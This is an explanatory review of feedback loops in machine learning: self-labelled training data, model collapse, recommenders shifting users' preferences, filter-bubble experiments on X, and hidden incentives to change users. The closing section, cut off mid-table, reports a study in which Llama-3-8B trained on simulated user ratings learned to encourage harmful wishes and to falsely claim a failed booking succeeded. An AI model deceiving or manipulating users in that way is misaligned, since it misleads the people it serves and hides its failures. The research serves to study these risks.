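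Suppose messages have scores from 1 to 1,000, and those scoring 601 or more are spam. The learner is designed to find a cutoff but isn't given its value. The halving algorithm, a standard method, predicts the label that most of the remaining possible cutoffs imply, then discards any cutoff that the actual label contradicts. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining cutoffs, so the algorithm makes at most ten mistakes if the labels are true.

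A single replayed label can prevent the algorithm from finding the correct cutoff. At first, the algorithm classifies a message with a score of 550 as spam, because most possible cutoffs are at or below 550. If that prediction comes back as a label, the algorithm discards every cutoff above 550, including the correct one.

Dmitriev and colleagues use a more cautious algorithm that begins by classifying everything as legitimate. It changes its rule only when a message it classifies as legitimate comes with a spam label, and then lowers its cutoff to that message's score. Because the cutoff only moves down, no earlier rule could have classified that message as spam, so the label must be true.

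Because of this caution, the cutoff may fall by only one point at a time, so the algorithm could make 400 mistakes before the cutoff reaches 601. With N possible scores, an adversary that can choose the messages can force any algorithm to make a number of mistakes proportional to N. If messages arrive at random instead, the expected number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the number of messages.

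The worst case is when the learner has given both answers for the same message and the labels it can trust are consistent with both. The adversary can then return either answer forever, and the learner can't discover which is true. The researchers proved that an algorithm that allows this can keep making mistakes at a constant rate.

For other sets of rules, the minimum number of mistakes depends on the Extended Threshold dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of cutoffs, like the 1,000 scores, that the rules can imitate. Some sets have a small Littlestone dimension, so a learner needs to make few mistakes when all labels are true, but their Extended Threshold dimension can be arbitrarily large.

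### Why minimising error can stop working

Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, replace the adversary with a random process in which each new label comes from the previous model with probability α and is otherwise correct. The learner keeps all its data, and some rule labels every example correctly. The usual approach, empirical risk minimisation, chooses the rule that makes the fewest errors on the training set. When all the labels are correct, that rule's error rate on new examples falls towards zero as the training set grows.

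They proved that this can fail when α is more than one half. Suppose each round has 1,000 cases, and a rare kind of case turns up one time in a thousand on average. There is a 37% chance that the first training set contains no rare cases, and the model may then label them wrongly. From then on, each rare case gets the model's wrong label with probability α and the right label otherwise, and the learner follows the majority. If α is 0.6, there is a 20% chance that the wrong labels stay ahead forever. If α is one half or less, the right labels will eventually get ahead, and the model will then label rare cases correctly too.

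This failure is far milder than that of a spam filter that inverts its predictions. The model gets only the rare cases wrong, and the permanent error that the theorem guarantees is tiny. But more data won't remove that error, and a rare case can matter a great deal in a hospital.

Amin and colleagues give two algorithms whose error does approach zero for any α below 1. The first occasionally deploys a model that labels cases at random, and trains only on data from those rounds. If α is 0.8, the labels are right 60% of the time, because 20% are true labels and half of the other 80%, which are random guesses, are right by chance. The learner can therefore find the correct rule with enough data. However, the random model is useless to anyone relying on it while it is deployed, and halving the error can take 16 times as much data.

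Any label that contradicts the previous model must be true, so the second algorithm treats these contradictions as examples of the model's errors and compares them with a random sample of all cases. It learns from the difference where the old model is wrong, and reverses the old predictions only there. Unlike error-only retraining, it keeps the old model and also uses ordinary cases. Halving the error takes roughly four times as much data.

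Both algorithms are mainly proofs that success is possible, since the paper leaves aside how much computation they need. The second also assumes that the learner knows α and that people never make mistakes. In practice people mislabel email, so when a label contradicts a good filter, the label will often be wrong.

### Model collapse

Generative models, which produce text or images, can also get worse when each version trains on the previous version's output. Researchers call this model collapse, and Amin and colleagues credit the idea to Shumailov and colleagues (2024). Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers can avoid it by keeping the original real data and adding each generation's output to it.

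Suppose each generation of a model estimates an average from equally noisy samples centred on the previous estimate. If it uses only the newest samples, the errors add up, and after 100 generations the variance of the estimate is 100 times its original value. If it averages all the samples so far, the variance never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the original, according to Amin and colleagues' formula.

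Researchers still disagree about whether this counts as avoiding collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) reproduces several of the eight definitions that an earlier paper found in the literature. Under the strictest, any increase in error compared with training on real data alone is a collapse, so 1.64 qualifies, but it would not under a definition that requires a rapid and critical decline.

Researchers also disagree about the results themselves. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists when developers mix real and synthetic data. It also cites an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable if developers train only on synthetic data, and treats accumulating data as a way to reduce it.

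Most of this research either supplies real data only at the start or assumes that developers can identify it later. On the internet, new human writing keeps appearing among AI-generated text without a label. According to *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026), no earlier work had analysed that mixture when developers also keep all their old data. The paper gives a criterion for avoiding collapse in this setting, but only for estimating a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), which is far simpler than a language model.

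## Do recommender systems change the tastes they learn from?

The feedback loops in hospitals and photo collections distort the labels. A recommender can have a feedback loop even if it records every click correctly, because its recommendations may change what people want to click on. In theory, these changes in preference can become extreme. Experiments on people have found small changes in opinion over a few weeks, but nobody seems to have measured the whole loop.

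### When interest feeds on itself

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang and colleagues at DeepMind represent a user's interest in each item by a number μ, which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. An item can be one video or a whole category, such as jazz. At each step the recommender shows a few items and the user clicks on some or none. The clicks can change both the recommender's estimates and the user's interests.

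To measure how far a user's interests have moved, the researchers square the change in each interest since the start, add up the squares and take the square root. They call the interests weakly degenerate if this distance is certain to pass every limit eventually, even if it falls back afterwards, and strongly degenerate if it is certain to pass every limit and stay beyond it.

Their first theorem gives conditions for weak degeneracy when a recommender keeps showing the same item. It requires a threshold level of interest. Whenever interest is at or above the threshold, the next showing must have a chance of raising it, and whenever interest is at or below the threshold, the next showing must have a chance of lowering it. A technical condition also rules out abrupt jumps in these chances.

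Those conditions are very easy to meet. Suppose a listener's interest in jazz each day is a fresh random draw from a bell curve that never changes. The theorem still applies, because interest can always go up or down the next day. The listener's interest will eventually exceed any limit, but it would take over a million years, on average, to land more than six standard deviations from the mean. Weak degeneracy therefore doesn't imply that anyone's taste has changed in the ordinary sense.

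The second theorem, for strong degeneracy, adds two conditions. The first is that a single showing can change interest by only a limited amount. The second is that each further showing must, on average, raise interest by at least some fixed amount once it is high enough, and lower it by at least that amount once it is low enough. Interest then goes to plus or minus infinity and never returns. The second condition is more doubtful, since people often tire of things they like.

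Jiang and colleagues also consider a simpler version in which a person's next level of interest is a fixed multiple of the current level plus a constant. The same equation described the navigation app's predictions, and again interest settles if the multiple is between −1 and 1. In their view, a person's psychology determines whether interest runs away, and the recommender only affects how fast.

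### Why accurate predictions speed it up

The researchers simulated one user and 100 items, with starting interests between −1 and 1. The recommender showed the user five items at each of 5,000 steps. The user clicked on an item with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ), where μ was the user's current interest in it. If the user clicked, that interest changed by δ; if not, it changed by −δ. Each item had its own δ, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01. The researchers averaged the results over 30 runs.

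| Current interest | Chance of a click | Average change if δ = 0.01 | Average change if δ = −0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 26.9% | −0.0046 | +0.0046 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | +0.0024 | −0.0024 |
| 2 | 88.1% | +0.0076 | −0.0076 |
| 5 | 99.3% | +0.0099 | −0.0099 |

If δ is 0.01 and interest starts at 0.5, it reaches 5 after about 640 showings, ignoring random variation. After 5,000 showings it is about 49, which is consistent with the scales of up to 40 or 50 in Jiang and colleagues' plots. The rise from 5 to 49 hardly changes behaviour, because the user already clicks 99.3% of the time at 5.

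When δ is negative, the user tires of items after clicking on them and gains interest in items after ignoring them, so interest returns towards zero. About half of the simulated items have a negative δ. The paper's statement that interest in every item goes to infinity is too strong, because the second theorem covers only items with a positive δ.

The researchers compared five recommenders, which changed the user's interests at different speeds.

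| Recommender, fastest first | How it chooses five items |
|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Knows every item's δ and shows the five highest |
| Oracle | Knows the user's current interests and shows the five highest |
| Thompson sampling | Makes a random guess at each item's click rate, based on past clicks, and shows the five highest guesses |
| UCB (upper confidence bound) | Shows items it has never shown, then those with the highest click rate plus an allowance for uncertainty |
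| Random | Shows any five |

The Oracle speeds up the change because it has perfect information about the user's interests and keeps showing their favourites. The user usually clicks on these items, which raises the user's interest in them and keeps them at the top. A recommender that makes mistakes spreads its recommendations over more items, so it changes the user's interest in each one less.

Choosing items at random spreads recommendations most evenly, showing each item once in 20 steps on average, or 250 times in the whole simulation. The item that started at 0.5 would then reach only about 1.6 instead of 49. But it would still reach 49 after 100,000 steps, because random choice reduces how often the recommender shows an item without changing how the user reacts to it.

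When the researchers added small random errors to the Oracle's estimates, the user's interests changed faster. Without errors, the Oracle kept recommending the items it had ranked highest at first, and some of those had a small δ. The errors led it to try other items in which the user's interest grew faster. Larger errors slowed the change again.

The Optimal Oracle does not account for whether the user likes an item. If one of its five items starts with negative interest, it may keep showing that item as the user dislikes it more and more. Jiang and colleagues write that this recommender also maximises clicks in the long run, but it can't do so then, because the user stops clicking on the item. None of the five recommenders learns to change users to get future clicks, which is a separate danger.

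### A growing supply of items

A recommender can avoid showing any one item too often if new ones keep arriving. A large fixed pool helps for a while. With 10,000 items, UCB needs 2,000 steps to show each one once, but it eventually starts to repeat items. A larger pool also makes both oracles faster because it gives them more items with a high δ to choose from.

To keep every item below a fixed number of showings, a recommender's pool of items must grow at least in proportion to time. A recommender that shows five items per step makes 50,000 showings in 10,000 steps. If its pool starts with 100 items and gains five per step, it ends with 50,100, enough to show each about once. If the pool instead grows with the square root of time, it might end with 600 items, each shown 83 times on average, and that average would keep rising.

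Jiang and colleagues tested two growth rates for the pool of items, in ten runs of 10,000 steps. When the pool grew in proportion to time, interests stopped drifting under Thompson sampling, UCB and random choice. When it grew with the square root of time, they stopped drifting under random choice and almost stopped under UCB, but not under Thompson sampling. Interests kept drifting under both oracles at either growth rate, because the oracles could keep recommending the same few items however many new ones arrived.

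The result for random choice with square-root growth may depend on how long the simulation runs. Each of the original 100 items would be shown about 128 times in 10,000 steps, and this number would keep rising. The drift has probably become too slow to see.

The remedy also depends on what counts as an item. A music service may add new jazz records every day, but if hearing any of them increases a listener's interest in jazz, playing each one counts as showing the same item again. The model treats interests in different items as independent, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

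### Narrower behaviour with unchanged tastes

People's choices can narrow even if their tastes stay the same. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users with fixed preferences. Each user chose one item per round for 100 rounds, and ten new items arrived every round.

The simulated users knew, on average, 98% of an item's value to them, but they favoured items near the top of the list. They multiplied an item's apparent value by n^−0.8, where n is its position, so they would choose the tenth item over the first only if it looked more than six times as valuable.

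The researchers compared six recommenders and repeated each simulation ten times. One recommended the most popular items, one matched items' attributes to each user, and one used the choices of the user's friends. Another used matrix factorisation, which estimates users' preferences and items' attributes from past choices. The last two, included for comparison, were a random recommender and an ideal one that was given the value of every item to every user.

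In one version, the researchers trained each recommender once, after 50 rounds. In the other, they retrained it every round from the eleventh onwards, using all previous choices, including those its recommendations had influenced.

The researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen. If two people have chosen 50 items each and share 10, the result is 10/90, or 11%. If they share 20, it is 20/80, or 25%.

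After a single round of training, paired users were slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference soon disappeared. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made them more alike than the ideal recommender did. This gap grew as training continued, without a matching increase in the value users got from their choices. Randomly paired users also became too alike, most of all under the popularity recommender.

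Users who lost the most value compared with the ideal recommender tended to be those whose choices had become most like their neighbour's. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may suffer most, because the recommender's simplified picture of users describes them poorly. Matrix factorisation and attribute matching made users alike to a similar degree, but matrix factorisation concentrated their choices on fewer items.

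This narrowing comes from a selection effect, so it should fade if the service starts to show people a wider range. In Jiang and colleagues' model, the user's interests would have changed even then. Click logs could look much the same in both cases. For example, Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis of the film site MovieLens, which found that both the recommendations and the films users chose became less diverse over time. That finding alone is not enough to tell whether anyone's taste had changed.

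Causal methods such as those in Krauth's thesis *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems* (2022) can correct the data for the selection effect, but they can't reverse a change in taste. Companies may miss the selection effect when they test a new recommender on old data because, as Chaney and colleagues point out, such tests favour recommenders similar to the one that produced the data.

### Why studies of filter bubbles disagree

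Much of the public debate about recommenders concerns political opinions. Cass Sunstein popularised the term "echo chamber" for the internet in 2001, and Eli Pariser introduced "filter bubble" in 2011. Researchers have since disagreed about whether either exists.

Researchers use the term "filter bubble" to mean different things. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) collected several definitions in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*. Pariser meant "a unique universe of information for each of us", which would include any personalised feed. A 2019 definition refers to people who choose to communicate mainly with one another, which doesn't require an algorithm. A 2022 definition requires a user's recommendations to become less diverse over time, so it excludes a feed that was narrow from the start. Jiang and colleagues use the term simply for the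 limited selection a recommender shows, and use "echo chamber" for interest that grows or shrinks with repeated exposure.

The teams also measured different things. One calculated how often people visited news sites with political views opposed to their own over four weeks, while another estimated the political slant of YouTube's recommendations. Both could be right about the same person, who might be recommended slanted videos but read a wide range of news.

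Stray and colleagues also criticise common methods. Observational studies can't separate the recommender's influence from users' own choices. Some researchers instead program bots to watch partisan videos and record what the platform recommends next. But a bot has no opinions to change, and it may watch one kind of video far more consistently than a person would, so such studies can exaggerate how much extreme material people receive.

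Some researchers propose measuring three things in the same study: what people engage with, what the platform shows them, and what they think. In a full feedback loop, what people engage with affects what the platform shows them, which affects what they think, which in turn affects what they engage with. The researchers found some evidence for each link, but the effects were often small or depended on the circumstances.

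The first link, from engagement to recommendations, is the least surprising because recommenders exist to respond to what people watch. Most of the research on the second, from recommendations to opinions, concerned advertising and traditional media, and the average effect of a single item was small. The third, from opinions to engagement, also seemed weak on average. People seek out material they agree with more than they avoid opposing views. In one study, people who read white supremacist sites were twice as likely as Yahoo! News readers to go to the *New York Times* site within a month. They may have gone to read articles that suited them or to see what they opposed.

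A feedback loop can be much weaker than any of its links, because their effects multiply. Suppose that when the slant of a person's clicks rises by 10 points, the slant of their feed rises by 8. That shifts their opinion by 0.8 points, which raises the slant of their later clicks by 0.4. Each pass through the loop therefore adds 4% of the previous increase, and the original 10 points eventually become about 10.4. This assumes that the person's opinion depends only on the current feed. If the effects of past feeds accumulate, as a user's interest does in Jiang and colleagues' simulation, even tiny steps can lead to a large change.

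### Switching the algorithm on and off

Experiments on real platforms can test whether a feed changes what people think. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. They reported in 2023 that the change affected how much political content people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. In a related experiment, researchers found no evidence that exposure to like-minded sources on Facebook increased polarisation.

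*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason why the Meta experiment found no effect. An algorithmic feed might change people's opinions when they first start to use it, and the change might persist after they switch it off. The researchers therefore ran an experiment on X (formerly Twitter) in the summer of 2023 that tested both switching the feed on and switching it off.

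Researchers randomly assigned US users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 3,759 had previously used the algorithmic feed and 1,206 the chronological one.

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction. Among people who had used the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), which would move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile.

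Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly affected people's party identification or their hostility towards the other party (affective polarisation).

Gauthier and colleagues think that the accounts people follow help explain the asymmetry. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted those of traditional news organisations. It also led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching the algorithm off. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so it can preserve some of the algorithm's influence. If so, switching to a chronological feed is a poor test of the effects an algorithm has already had.

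The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Among the users initially on the chronological feed whose accounts the researchers could check, 11.7% of those who switched followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. This comparison included only 556 people, so the difference is roughly ten people. Users who had already left X's default feed may also respond differently from those who had kept it, which could explain some of the asymmetry.

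Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the effects were small by the usual conventions, but that they appeared after only seven weeks and people have used algorithmic feeds for years. Deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues, according to a summary from the University of St.Gallen.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between feeds changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran a more targeted experiment, described in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), in which they changed the position of certain posts within X's algorithmic feed. *Science* published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

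The researchers recruited 1,256 US Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 election campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model, which checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. The researchers targeted posts that expressed at least four of the eight. These posts made up about 10.6% of what participants saw before the intervention.

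The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days, then reranked them for seven. In one experiment, with 727 participants, it moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen treatment group, which cut that group's exposure to them by 91% compared with the control group. In the other, with 529 participants, it added hostile posts to the treatment group's feeds, which raised exposure by 23%.

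| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after (0 to 100) | +2.11 (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth, in surveys inside the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, in surveys inside the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, in surveys inside the feed (0 to 100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

A summary from Northeastern University also gives an average change of about two points in each direction for the published version. Most participants (74%) said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

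The intervals for warmth the day after the experiment nearly include zero, so the true effects could be much smaller than two points. Oddly, a 91% cut and a 23% increase had effects of similar size. People may react more strongly to additional hostile posts than to the absence of familiar ones, or the similarity may be due to chance. The changes in anger and sadness were no longer detectable after the experiment.

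Piccardi and colleagues compare the two-point effects with about three years of rising hostility between American parties. The comparison helps show how large the effects were, but the national trend has persisted, and nobody knows whether the experimental effects did.

The experiment gives little evidence that changed feelings in turn change engagement. The researchers found no significant difference in how often participants visited X, liked posts or shared them. But the measurements were imprecise. Participants who saw more hostile posts shared 1.07% of posts, about twice the control group's 0.52%, and even that difference was not statistically significant.

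Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts did not attract more than moderate ones. Piccardi and colleagues infer that algorithms designed for engagement probably already promote hostile posts as a side effect of promoting political posts, though they did not test this directly.

The two X studies do not necessarily conflict, even though only one found an effect on hostility between parties. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts during an election campaign and included only people whose feeds contained at least 5% political or social content. Gauthier and colleagues compared whole feeds a year earlier, among a broader group of users.

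### What a few weeks can't show

Short experiments can't reveal whether small effects add up over time. Suppose a week of hostile posts makes someone two points colder towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and every later week adds another two. If nothing faded, the total after a year would be 104 points, more than the scale allows, so the change must slow down. The final effect depends heavily on how much fades.

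| Share of the accumulated effect that fades each week | After 1 week | After 7 weeks | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 14 | No limit |
| 10% | 2 | 10.4 | 20 |
| 50% | 2 | 4.0 | 4 |

A one-week experiment would produce the same result in all three cases. Extending the treatment to seven weeks could distinguish them, as could a follow-up survey some weeks after it ended. Piccardi and colleagues measured the effect only during the experiment and on the day after it.

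An average can also hide large changes in a few people. An average change of two points could mean that everyone moved by two points, or that one person in 20 moved by 40 and the rest didn't move. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups they had planned to compare, including Democrats and Republicans, but a study of this size could easily miss a small group that reacted unusually.

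The effects of repeated retraining are even harder to study. On X, everyone in an experiment uses a platform whose algorithm has already learned from millions of other people. If that algorithm has changed what people post, or made the whole population more alike, it has affected both the treatment and control groups, so comparing them won't reveal the change. The X experiments changed what individuals saw but did not compare a model retrained on its own users' clicks with one that wasn't.

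To measure that effect, researchers would need to divide users into separate populations, each with its own recommender. They would retrain some of the recommenders on their own users' behaviour for many rounds, leave the others unchanged, and use surveys, not clicks, to measure everyone's tastes. That would require a platform's cooperation and a lot of engineering. Krauth notes that even researchers with access to a platform usually have to infer things like happiness from ratings and clicks, which the recommender may already have influenced.

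Political opinions may also be a poor guide to other tastes. Friends, newspapers and party loyalties help keep people's political views stable, but people may have little reason to resist a new kind of music. The X experiments therefore can't settle whether repeatedly playing jazz to someone makes them a jazz fan.

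## Can a system learn to change its users because changed users score better?

A music service may turn someone into a jazz fan by accident, as the recommenders in Jiang and colleagues' simulation did with their favoured items. But if jazz fans are easier to please, training may reward the service for converting people. Suppose engineers judge the service by the share of songs that people play to the end. Listeners with mixed tastes finish 60% of songs and jazz fans finish 90%. Converting a listener takes a week of unwanted jazz, during which they finish only 40%. Conversion therefore lowers the score from 60% to 40% in the first week but raises the two-week average from 60% to 65%. Training that rewards the two-week average favours a service that converts listeners, even though nobody asked for that behaviour.

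Better training might reduce accidental drift, but if changing users raises the system's score, it will make the system better at changing them.

### How an outer training process can reveal an incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that can improve their scores by changing their own input data. Such a change can be desirable. A collision alarm is meant to make drivers brake, which prevents the collisions it predicts. But a news recommender that improves its accuracy by driving away unpredictable readers has changed the task instead of getting better at it.

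An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the score. Krueger and colleagues call it hidden if the learner acts as though it were absent, and revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than by chance. For example, the incentive to convert jazz listeners is hidden if the system learns only from the current song.

The researchers built two simple tests to find out which training methods reveal such an incentive. In the first, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The best prediction for any single round is zero for both, but if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other will be exactly zero in the next round.

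Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Honest predictions have an average squared error of 1 for each number, or 2 in total. Predicting just over 0.5 for the first number raises its error to about 1.25 but cuts the error on the second to 0 from the next round onwards, so the total falls to about 1.25. A learner that adjusts its predictions to reduce the current error won't find this strategy, because the benefit comes one round later.

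Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way to tune learning systems. It trains many copies of a learner in parallel. After a fixed number of steps, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. A learner that happens to predict more than 0.5 for a while has a low error when the learners are ranked, so it gets copied. Each learner still adjusts itself only to reduce its current error, but population-based training selects learners whose earlier predictions made the current task easier.

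The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but a learner that always defects earns −½ per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. The researchers set the learner to count only its immediate reward, so it should defect. Cooperation is a failure here because it shows that the learner is giving up reward now to improve its future situation.

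The ordinary learners almost always passed both tests without population-based training but often failed with it, especially when the population was large and the rankings were frequent. Some failed even when copies were ranked after every step, which leaves no time for an investment to bring a return. The likely reason is that a copy that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time, so it tends to earn 0 and rank above the habitual defectors, which earn −½.

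The same correlation can mislead a learner with no outer process. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½. But a learner that tends to repeat itself mostly defects after defecting, for a reward of −½, and cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0. In three of five runs, Q-learning kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time, although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards.

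### Swapping the learners around

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a learner gives up immediate reward to make its current copy more rewarding later, another learner gets the benefit, so the sacrifice no longer improves the first learner's ranking. If there are more learners than steps between rankings, no learner returns to an earlier copy before the next ranking.

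Context swapping cut the unwanted behaviour to nearly its normal level in both tests. The main exception was a population of ten learners ranked after every step, who still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It worked less well in a simulated news service, where showing a reader an article increased that reader's interest in its topic. The more the top article interested readers, the more likely they became to return. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience was typically all one type of reader.

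Readers in this simulation would have changed anyway, because Krueger and colleagues built that into it. A more accurate recommender might also change people more by accident. They therefore compared recommenders of equal accuracy, and found that population-based training caused larger changes only above 60% accuracy. This is better evidence of an incentive than the raw change in readers. However, it comes from a toy model, and the results depended on readers leaving faster than their interests changed. Context swapping did not solve the problem, even though the service used 20 learners and ranked them every ten steps.

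Companies can create a similar outer process without population-based training. If a company tries two versions of a recommender on different users for a month and keeps the one with more clicks, it may select the version that changed its users more. This can happen even if the engineers trained both versions to predict only the next click.

### Forecasting a change in preferences

One way to reduce this risk is to estimate, before releasing a recommender, how it will change people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen. Preferences don't appear in such records, so the model infers them from choices, using an assumed rule for how people choose between items. The researchers then used the model to simulate a user's next choice under a new recommender,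 added that choice to the user's history, estimated the user's new preferences and repeated the process.

Someone still has to decide which changes are acceptable. The paper treats two baselines as relatively safe: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, which approximate having no recommender. It scores every item a user chose by the user's preferences at that moment, by the initial preferences, and by the preferences under random recommendations. Training a recommender on the sum of the three scores penalises it for making people like things they would otherwise have disliked.

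The researchers tested this on simulated users who behaved more predictably if they had certain preferences, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them towards those preferences. The table shows the average total score per user.

| Preferences used to score the choices | Trained on immediate engagement | Trained on long-term engagement | Long-term, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
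| The user's at that moment | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Long-term training produced the most engagement, but its recommendations had slightly negative value by users' original standards. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. The paper calls this reduction slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

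The figures above come from the simulated users' true preferences, which a real company could never see. When the researchers used their learned model instead, it overestimated the scores of the recommender trained on long-term engagement. It estimated 1.28 by the initial preferences, when the true score was −0.08, and 2.05 by the preferences under random recommendations, when the true score was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. The penalty also worked when the researchers used the learned model for training.

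These results show that the method can work when the incentive exists. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a recommender would act on that incentive, and they note that recommenders in some real services may not do so. Their method could also penalise a service for a change that users welcome, such as learning to enjoy difficult books.

### Which preferences should count?

More data alone would not solve that last problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a system knows exactly how people's preferences change, and shows that it is still unclear what the system should do.

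In their main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently values being shown one at −100, but would value it at +100 once he believed in them. If the system then stops showing them to him, he returns to his original views.

Suppose leaving Bob alone scores zero, and each action is scored by his preferences at the time. Showing him one conspiracy theory gives a total score of −100, two give 0, and three give +100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him. The original Bob would object to this as strongly as the converted Bob would object to a system that left him alone.

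Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts.

| Rule | Whose preferences judge the system | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Converts Bob if it plans far enough ahead |
| Final | The person's at the end | Converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can prevent legitimate changes of mind |
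| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving on the natural course |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they change | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| Myopic | The person's now, for the next step only | Can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
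| Unambiguous desirability | Every set the person could have, all of which must rate the system at least as good as inaction | Leaves Bob alone, but often allows nothing useful |

If the system scores everything by a person's initial preferences, it gains nothing from making that person easier to please. But if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, and would convert him back if he ever changed his mind. Regular retraining might not help, because Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories each time the engineers asked what he wanted. His answers would be accurate, but training on them would keep reinforcing the system's earlier influence.

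The same rule can also make someone miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that follows his initial preferences encourages him to become one. He does and hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his former self would have wanted it to.

Making every system short-sighted to avoid these difficulties would also remove any influence that takes time to show a benefit, as in the jazz example. Carroll and colleagues considered a simple setting with two sets of preferences, in which a user can move from the first to the second but not back. They proved that a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to cause this change if the best long-run average score after it exceeds the best without it.

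But some influence raises the system's score immediately and does its damage later. Clickbait gets clicks right away but gradually makes people trust the service less. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further may avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning partly to reduce clickbait. No single planning horizon rules out every harmful kind of influence.

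The mathematics doesn't determine which Bob is right either. Suppose the system offers exercise classes instead of conspiracy theories to someone who hates exercise but would come to love it. The numbers could be the same in both cases, yet many people would now side with the later self. Carroll and colleagues conclude that somebody has to make a moral judgement about which influence is legitimate, or accept a system so cautious that it may do nothing. They are cautiously optimistic because people regularly help one another in acceptable ways without solving this problem.

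### Training a chatbot on its users' ratings

The question is more pressing for chat assistants because they can adapt what they say to each user. Developers usually train them on ratings from paid reviewers, but users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are free and plentiful. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when developers repeatedly train assistants on these user ratings.

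The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. They collected conversations and ratings, trained the model to produce more replies like the well-rated ones and fewer like the others, and repeated the process with the new model. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. The researchers used four settings, with 128,000 opening situations in total.

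| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Help with a booking | No mention that the booking had failed | To claim success, ignore the error or discourage the trip |
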